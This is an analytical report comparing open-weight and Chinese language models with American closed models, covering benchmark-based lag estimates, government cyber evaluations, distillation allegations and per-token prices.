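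K3's index score fell 13 points between July and October, although the model did not change. More than half of the drop is probably due to version 4.3 of the index replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Moonshot reported 88 percent for K3, with Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which K3 scored 13 percent. The test has a weight of 10 percent, so the difference lowers K3's index score by about 7.5 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has only 66 tasks, also accounts for about half of K3.1 Pro's 11-point gain over K3. K3.1 Pro scored 54 points higher on the test, which adds 5.4 points to its index score.

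Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis' index, with a score of 55 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) puts Claude Opus 5.5 three points ahead at that time. By 1 November, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) was already adding version 5.0 scores to an online gallery of model designs, so Artificial Analysis had moved to a newer version of the index before anyone could download K3.1 Pro.

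The later score of 46 appears in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, a page that compares Moonshot's models, and must come from version 5.0 or 5.0.1. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) mixes results from the older and newer versions. It reports a score of 46 to 47 points and a deficit of 11 to 12 points, which fit the newer versions, and a fourth-place ranking, which fits the older one.

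K3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind to 11 or 12 within six weeks, partly because newer closed models came out and partly because the index's tests changed. Version 5.0 gave Terminal-Bench Science a weight of 15 percent. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 25 points on that test, which is worth 3.8 points on the index.

### One scale for all dates

Measuring a lag over several years requires a scale that survives changes of test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), puts models and benchmarks on the same numerical scale. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which relates a model's expected score to its ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

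$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $a_b$ describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The fitted values are the ones that together best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap.

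scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a newsletter analysis, gives an example from Anthropic's own version of the index. GPQA Diamond has a difficulty just under 130 on that scale and Claude 3 Opus has slightly less ability, so the formula predicts a score a little below 50 percent. The model actually scored 50.4.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the company's newer Progress Index as an estimate of the same kind, across its own tests. Scores on such a scale can change when new data are added. Epoch AI gave the May 2025 version of R1 139.6 points in an earlier table and 142.2 in a later one, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.0, so the gap shrank by a quarter although neither model had changed.

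### Reading a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applies a simple rule to the Progress Index. Take an open model with score $S$, and let $T(S)$ be the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least $S$. Then

$$\text{lag on day } t = t - T(S)$$

and the lag at release uses the day the open model's weights came out. K3.1 Pro scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

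According to EconoTimes' headline, K3.1 Pro reached the American level "Within 93 Days", but that figure wrongly includes the 29 days after the model became available for anyone to download. If the model's release is dated to 23 October, when Moonshot announced it and customers could first use it, the gap is 52 days.

Raschka names the matching closed model only for the last two releases in the table below. For each of the other three, counting back by the stated gap gives the exact release date of a well-known closed model, which is very likely the match.

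| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release | Closed model released on the matching day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

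The lag shrank across the three Chinese releases, but Llama was closer to the frontier in mid-2024 than R1 was six months later. The Progress Index also places R1 no higher than the September preview of o1, a less favorable result than DeepSeek's own comparison with the full version.

Small differences in score can change the lag a lot, because the top score among closed models rises in steps. In Epoch AI's later table, GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, just below the 150.00 of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so its lag was eight months. Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days after GLM-5.1 and scored 151.60, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025, so its lag was about five months. Epoch AI's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Much of that uncertainty may be common to all the models, which would make their order more certain than the intervals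 suggest, but the lag for a single model could easily be off by a month or two.

### Averages and task length

The lag is also shortest at release and grows until a better open model comes out. K3's lag was 95 days on 27 July, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days later. If no other open model had passed K3 in the meantime, the lag would have grown to 195 days and averaged 145 days, or almost five months, over the period. An average over time should therefore be longer than Raschka's figures, even if everyone agreed on the scores.

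Epoch AI finds a longer gap, with the best open models trailing the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so this index shows no sign that open models are catching up. When Epoch AI launched the index, it observed that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete. By that rule, an 8-point gap means about a threefold difference in task length.

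Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses task length to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Its data come from METR, a research organisation that records how long tasks take people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. By Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months, which it equates with closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long.

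The 4.4-month lag and the ratio of 1.74 match at the closed models' pace, since $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$. So the 4.4 months, like Raschka's lag, measures how long ago closed models were where open ones are now. scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is the time open models would need to reach the present closed level. Open models are improving faster, so they would make up a ratio of 1.74 in 3.1 months.

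Because the doubling times differ, the lag also can't stay at 4.4 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months. A modest error in either doubling time would change that projection a lot, and Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's.

### A forecast for 3 December 2026

An earlier trend line had open models catching up even sooner. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) plotted how far open models lagged on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take the date very seriously, and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across those benchmarks was almost completely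 flat, at just under five months.

The straight line predicted a lag of zero, which would have required an open model as good as the best closed one. On 3 December, Raschka found K3.1 Pro at 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 368. Dborin used a different index, the Intelligence Index, but K3.1 Pro was 11 or 12 points behind the best closed model there too, so the prediction was wrong on both. The flat average of five months was closer, although the lag Raschka measured, 93 days, is well below it.

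Dborin's breakdown suggests why the straight-line projection failed. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lags in most other areas had grown moderately. Coding and agent tasks made up at least half of the index at the time, so rapid progress in coding could pull the overall lag down. But the coding lag had little further to fall, and the projection extended the overall decline at the same rate.

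### China against the United States

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States. The two overlap because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but Amazon Ergo is an open American model and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max is a closed Chinese one. On 3 December Ergo, the best American open model, had a lag of 177 days, 84 days longer than that of the best Chinese open model.

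Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. This is longer than its four-month estimate for open models, partly because it includes a period when Chinese labs were much further behind and Meta's Llama was among the leading open models. The three-month difference between the averages therefore doesn't measure the gap between Chinese and open models in 2026.

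In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". That is a statement about scores, and a few points can still take months to make up. scaling01 calculated the time for K3 in July, using the closest American models above and below it and counting from Moonshot's announcement:

| Index | American models on either side of K3 | K3's lag | Lag from fitted trends |
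|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI (preliminary score) | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

K3 was thus six weeks behind by one index and five months behind by the other on the same day. scaling01 prefers the longer figure, arguing that Artificial Analysis chose its weights by hand and gave 58 percent of the weight to agents and coding, where labs can see what the tests reward and train for it. K3 was weaker elsewhere, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 had predicted an ECI of 158.3 from K3's Intelligence Index score, but the individual benchmarks gave 155.5.

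scaling01 accepts that the Intelligence Index matches users' experience well and treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. That may be the more relevant quality for chip demand, since office work and coding use far more tokens than research mathematics.

scaling01 also made a forecast. Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model with an estimated ECI of 161, in March 2027, and probably no earlier than late December 2026. Fable 5, at 160, is nearly as strong, and K3.1 Pro had already passed it on the Progress Index when its weights came out in early November. The forecast looks too pessimistic, unless K3.1 Pro does worse on Epoch AI's tests than on those of Artificial Analysis, as K3 did.

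### Fresh tests for each era

SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a single scale, because each benchmark is useful only until developers have improved their scores so much that it no longer separates their models. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and uses about four tests for each. Within an era, the best result on each test counts as 100, and a model's composite score is the simple average of its results. SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself, using software and hardware from each open model's time to run it.

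Cloutier and colleagues then measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. The reasoning era starts in September 2024 with o1-preview. R1 scored 12.1 points below it, and R1's May 2025 update matched it after 8.5 months. The agent era starts in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

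That decline is based on three eras, and the starting point of the last one is debatable. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own agent tests, and GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass it. If the last era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The method also stops counting once an open model matches the era's first closed one, even though the closed labs have released newer models by then. In the agent era, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average, which left time for nearly three more releases during the 4.8 months of catch-up.

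The choice of tests also affects the measured gap. Raschka's 130-day lag for R1 is measured from the same model, o1-preview, so on the Progress Index R1 had caught up by January 2025, four months earlier than on SemiAnalysis's tests.

All these indices measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes available to the public, and Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, the public waited about 114 days for Fable 5. Both delays are longer than K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag. The delay matters less to customers, who can't buy an unreleased model, than to anyone comparing what the labs can build.

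K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite for the agent era, but SemiAnalysis's staff prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. Cloutier and colleagues say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work. They consider public benchmarks especially imperfect because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble them.

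A ranking from actual use supports them. 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open models on Agent Arena but only 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 long user sessions. It ran commands far more reliably than K3, scoring +7.9 percent against −4.5, which fits the jump on Terminal-Bench. But the score for users explicitly confirming that the job was done rose only from +3.8 to +3.9 percent. Tests with private questions and tests of cyber skills, which are harder to train for, also tend to show a longer lag than these indices do.

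## Tests the developers had not seen

The best Chinese models usually trail the frontier by more on held-out tests, which their developers have not seen, than on public ones. The US government's testers put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek had estimated three to six months. Developers usually have not seen a customer's own work either, so the longer lag may be the better guide to how long closed labs can charge premium prices.

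### The first American government tests

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

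CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking two months later and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
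| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. That seems harsh, given that it gained 14 points on CVE-Bench and about 7 on each mathematics test. K2 Thinking was close to GPT-5 on most of the question-and-answer tests but well behind it on the cyber tasks, which require an agent. Cybench is public, so secret questions can't be the only reason for the gap.

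### DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks

CAISI published its evaluation of V4-Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after the model's release. The evaluation used nine benchmarks across five domains, and two of the benchmarks were held out. In PortBench, which CAISI built, an agent must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used its "semi-private" questions, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

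CAISI chose the suite before it had the results, so it could not select the tests on which V4-Pro did worst. It ran the model on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. Because CAISI ran the weights itself, it did not have to send the questions to DeepSeek. Testers of a closed model have to send their questions to servers they don't control, so any leak is more likely to help the closed model.

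| Test | Domain | Questions | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software | Held out | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Held out | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
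| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96 | 94 | 99 |

V4-Pro averages 87.8 percent on the last six tests, slightly above Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, and four points below GPT-5.5. On the first three, it averages 41 percent, compared with 56 for Opus 4.6 and 76 for GPT-5.5. CAISI's eight-month estimate therefore depends heavily on these three tests, one of which is public.

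### From percentages to odds

CAISI combines the results with item response theory, which Epoch AI also uses, but its version is simpler. It works with individual tasks and has no separate slope for each benchmark. A model $i$ with ability $\theta_i$ solves a task $j$ of difficulty $\delta_j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

For the V4-Pro evaluation, CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

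The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that model $i$ solves task $j$ are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves $e^{\theta_1 - \theta_2}$, so the ratio is the same for every task.

CAISI reports ability on a stretched scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten and 200 points roughly triple them. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4-Pro has 800, so the ratio of their odds is

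$$10^{(1260 - 800)/400} = 10^{1.15} \approx 14$$

The rounded rule of three times per 200 points gives a ratio of about 12.5. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio is between about 11 and 18 if the two errors are independent.

With 14 times the odds of success, GPT-5.5 should solve a task 93 percent of the time if V4-Pro solves it half the time, and 61 percent of the time if V4-Pro solves it 10 percent of the time. If V4-Pro already succeeds 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.8 percent of the time, a difference too small to notice on a mathematics test with 30 problems. Two models can therefore score nearly the same on easy tests even when one is much more capable.

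The single ratio is an approximation. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 4.4 times V4-Pro's on ARC-AGI-2 but only 1.3 times on FrontierScience. The ratio for a whole benchmark is generally lower than the ratio for one task, because a benchmark mixes tasks that are easy for both models with tasks that are too hard for both. That probably doesn't explain all of the difference between these two tests. V4-Pro also seems to be relatively better at science questions than at abstract puzzles, and a single ability score can't reflect that.

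### From odds to eight months

To measure the lag, CAISI plots ability against release date. It draws a straight line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart. V4-Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out roughly eight months earlier, in August 2025.

GPT-5.5 came out the day before V4-Pro, eight and a half months after GPT-5. If GPT-5 also had about 800 points, the same figures imply that American models gained 460 points in that time, or 54 a month. At that rate, V4-Pro's 28-point margin equals only about two weeks of progress, and it matters far less than the choice of tests.

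CAISI contrasts its result with those from the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. On those benchmarks, CAISI says, V4-Pro appears about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were then two months old. This makes DeepSeek's claim sound bolder than it was, because DeepSeek had acknowledged being more than two months behind.

### Objections and a second full evaluation

CAISI gives each domain the same weight. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts for a fifth of the total. CAISI also ran only one cyber test on V4-Pro, which counts for another fifth, and PortBench is half of the software domain, or a tenth of the total. These three tests, which have large gaps, make up about half the weight of V4-Pro's nine tests, but would make up only a third if every test counted equally. A different weighting would give a different estimate of the gap in months, and no weighting is obviously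 correct.

The cyber score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4-Pro on only some of the tasks and used the ability model to predict its results on the rest. All the agents used the same basic harness and a fixed token budget, which makes the comparison fair in one sense but may lower the score of a model that depends on long reasoning or on its own harness.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection to the statistics. They point out that the standard methods were developed for exams taken by people. AI benchmarks typically have fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI had 35 models, so it had at most 35 results for estimating the difficulty of any one task.

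Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench, because it is private. This is more of a problem because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers chip export controls. The department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to the first DeepSeek evaluation by saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Fixing the suite in advance is a good defence against picking results, but readers still have to trust CAISI's choice of suite.

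CAISI's next full evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), addressed some of these points by explaining the ability model more fully and adding error margins for individual tests. It found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which meant a lag of about six months. CAISI again took some care to treat the Chinese model fairly. For example, it used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

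The drop from eight months to six is weak evidence that China is catching up, because the tests changed. The later suite left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4-Pro had done badly, and added a second cyber test. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro scored very similarly on the eight tests they shared. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 got 41.7 percent and V4-Pro 43.8, each with a margin of error of about five points. The largest difference was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39 and V4-Pro an estimated 32.

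### Cyber scores

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities together in July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a small selection of tests and bases its overall ability estimate for K3 on just one, the 41-task ExploitBench. K3 scored 32.2 percent, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, and the leading American models averaged 76.2, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

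This was a striking result for a model that, as Taboga notes, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at release. But the 44-point gap is between K3 and the top scorer. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published days earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent on the same benchmark and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent. K3 was thus within nine points of GPT-5.5, a model less than three months older. The comparison is rough because GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between the two reports.

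In a longer test, a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On both tests, K3 did clearly better than the previous open model but remained far from the frontier.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models AISI tested through most of 2025. AISI says its set-up probably slightly understates the open models' abilities, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

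Epoch AI gets a similar result with a cyber version of its Capabilities Index, which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one scale, as described in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. In October 2026, the best open model on that scale was GLM-5.3, which matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced the finding that month in *The Epoch Brief*. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag for 2026 is four months.

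The cyber lag may soon become harder to interpret. Epoch AI's chart places Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted Anthropic model from April 2026, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a low cyber score for that model could reflect a safety decision and be a poor guide to its other abilities.

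### Training for public tests

The difference between public and private test results extends beyond CAISI's small sample. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 trail closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach the same score on a benchmark, measured at regular score intervals, usually every 5 percentage points. By this measure, the lag was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

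The usual explanation for the gap between public and private results is that open-model developers train for the public tests. In the crudest form, benchmark questions remain in the training data and the model memorises the answers. More often, a lab builds practice tasks that resemble a benchmark, or keeps whichever version scores best on it. American labs can do all of this too, so the gap suggests only that Chinese labs do it more or have less other data to train on.

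PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified provide a partial check, since one is private, the other is public and both test software engineering:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 26.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 |

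The difference between SWE-Bench and PortBench scores is largest for the two Chinese models, as the explanation predicts, but it is nearly as large for Opus 4.8. Either Anthropic also trained heavily for tasks like those in SWE-Bench, or PortBench requires something else that Opus 4.8 and the Chinese models lack. A large difference therefore does not by itself prove that a lab trained for the public test.

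Private benchmarks have their own biases. They tend to be newer and harder, so they separate strong models better. To keep their questions from the developers, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured service can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this hosting problem by running V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 itself, and still found large gaps on PortBench.

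### Distillation

Another explanation is that Chinese labs distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Distillation is a standard technique when a lab owns both models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

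In September, a joint cybersecurity advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the accused. It alleges that the six firms extracted billions of tokens from American models, that the Chinese government probably knew, and that this extraction was the core of the firms' development strategy. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026), the advisory also lists the American models that each firm targeted.

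Those volumes, though large for a customer, are small for a training run. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would produce 160 billion tokens, about half a percent of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. Copying on this scale could not replace pre-training, but it could help a great deal in post-training, where relatively few good examples can change how a model behaves. It could also save a lab much of the work of finding out what to teach. According to the advisory, distillation makes development much faster and cheaper. Taboga regards both its effectiveness and its cost as unresolved.

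The labs dispute that copying explains their progress. DeepSeek said during the peer review of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although some of the web pages used to train V3 contained text generated by those models. Moonshot says K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, such as Kimi Delta Attention. A lab can't get a new attention mechanism by copying another model's answers, but architecture is separate from training data, so Moonshot's reply does not show where its post-training examples came from.

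American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation before K3.1 Pro was released, and some Chinese commentators present the model as proof that Chinese progress doesn't depend on copying. Artificial Analysis calculated that K3.1 Pro would cut the open models' deficit on its index from 12 points to 3. This counts against the strongest claim, that Chinese progress would stop without access to American models. But Moonshot may have used answers it had collected from American models earlier, or the defences may not have blocked all distillation.

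The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that distillation could account for K3's weak cyber results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards for their tests, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

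The argument fits K3 but fits other models less well. CAISI puts GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall abilities level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Its cyber lag is about two months shorter than its general lag, whereas blocked cyber answers should make it longer. V4-Pro also has large deficits on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, in areas where Anthropic has no reason to block requests. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into K3's cyber training.

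### Errors over long tasks

A related argument holds that copied behaviour fails on long tasks because errors compound. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and the model has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a fatal error at each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole task fails is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T$$

A model with an error rate of 1 percent per step would fail a 100-step task about 63 percent of the time ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). Two models could therefore have similar scores on short questions and very different ones on agent tasks.

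The formula applies to any model, however its developer trained it, but it assumes that errors are independent. The case against copying is that it breaks this assumption. If a lab trains mostly on examples of a stronger model succeeding, its own model gets few examples of what to do after a mistake. An error then puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another, so it fails more often than the formula predicts. But an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better than predicted. Reinforcement learning, which Moonshot used extensively for K3, trains this skill by letting a model practise from its own failed attempts.

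AISI's results give the argument some support. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short cyber tasks but by almost seven on the long exercises. V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. On the 32-step exercise, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier. AISI considers the long exercises weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a particular cyber skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

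Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions and better at recovering from failed approaches. K3 also solved tasks on CyScenarioBench, where every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. The remaining gap with the frontier is in reliability. K3 completed the 32-step exercise in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

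## Prices and the cost of a finished task

In January 2025, output from DeepSeek's R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as output from OpenAI's o1-preview. By July 2026, Kimi K3's output cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 used more tokens to do the same work, so customers saved less than half on a finished job. DeepSeek and Z.ai still sold somewhat weaker models for far less. Estimating chip demand also requires knowing whether a model's price covers the cost of serving it.

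### Posted prices

The table compares Chinese models with American ones that customers might have bought instead. The prices for January 2025 and July 2026 come from Taboga, those for April from CAISI, and the August rate from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. For October, Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

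| Date | Chinese model | Input / output | American model | Input / output | Output price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 / $2.19 | o1-preview | $15 / $60 | 27 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 / $2.19 | GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | 4.6 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.74 / $3.48 | GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 / $4.50 | 1.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | 2.0 |
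| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | 3.3 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | $1.40 / $4.40 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | 6.8 |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak hours | $1.32 / $3.96 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | 13 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | 1.0 |

R1's widely quoted 27-fold discount is so large in good part because the comparison is with o1-preview, which was expensive even by American standards. That was the right comparison for reasoning, but R1 was only 4.6 times cheaper than GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. American prices then fell. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) note in *DeepSeek Debrief*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter, that OpenAI had recently cut its flagship's price by 80 percent. A cut of that size would shrink a 27-fold gap to about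 5.5-fold even if Chinese prices stayed the same.

Moonshot narrowed the price gap further by raising its own prices. K3's output cost $15, compared with $4 for K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro cost a third less than K3. The cheapest models are not all Chinese. Grok 4.5, a closed American model, cost $2 for input and $6 for output in July, well below K3.

Meanwhile, the price of a fixed level of ability kept falling. Mozilla finds that the lowest price for a GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. A Chinese lab can therefore charge close to American prices for its newest model even as last year's abilities become much cheaper.

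### DeepSeek's cut and increase

DeepSeek changed V4-Pro's price sharply in both directions within four months of its release. These are the rates per million tokens:

| V4-Pro price | Uncached input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, April 2026 | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| After the 75 percent cut | $0.435 | $0.003625 | $0.87 |
| From 16 August, peak hours | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 |
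| From 16 August, other hours | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 |

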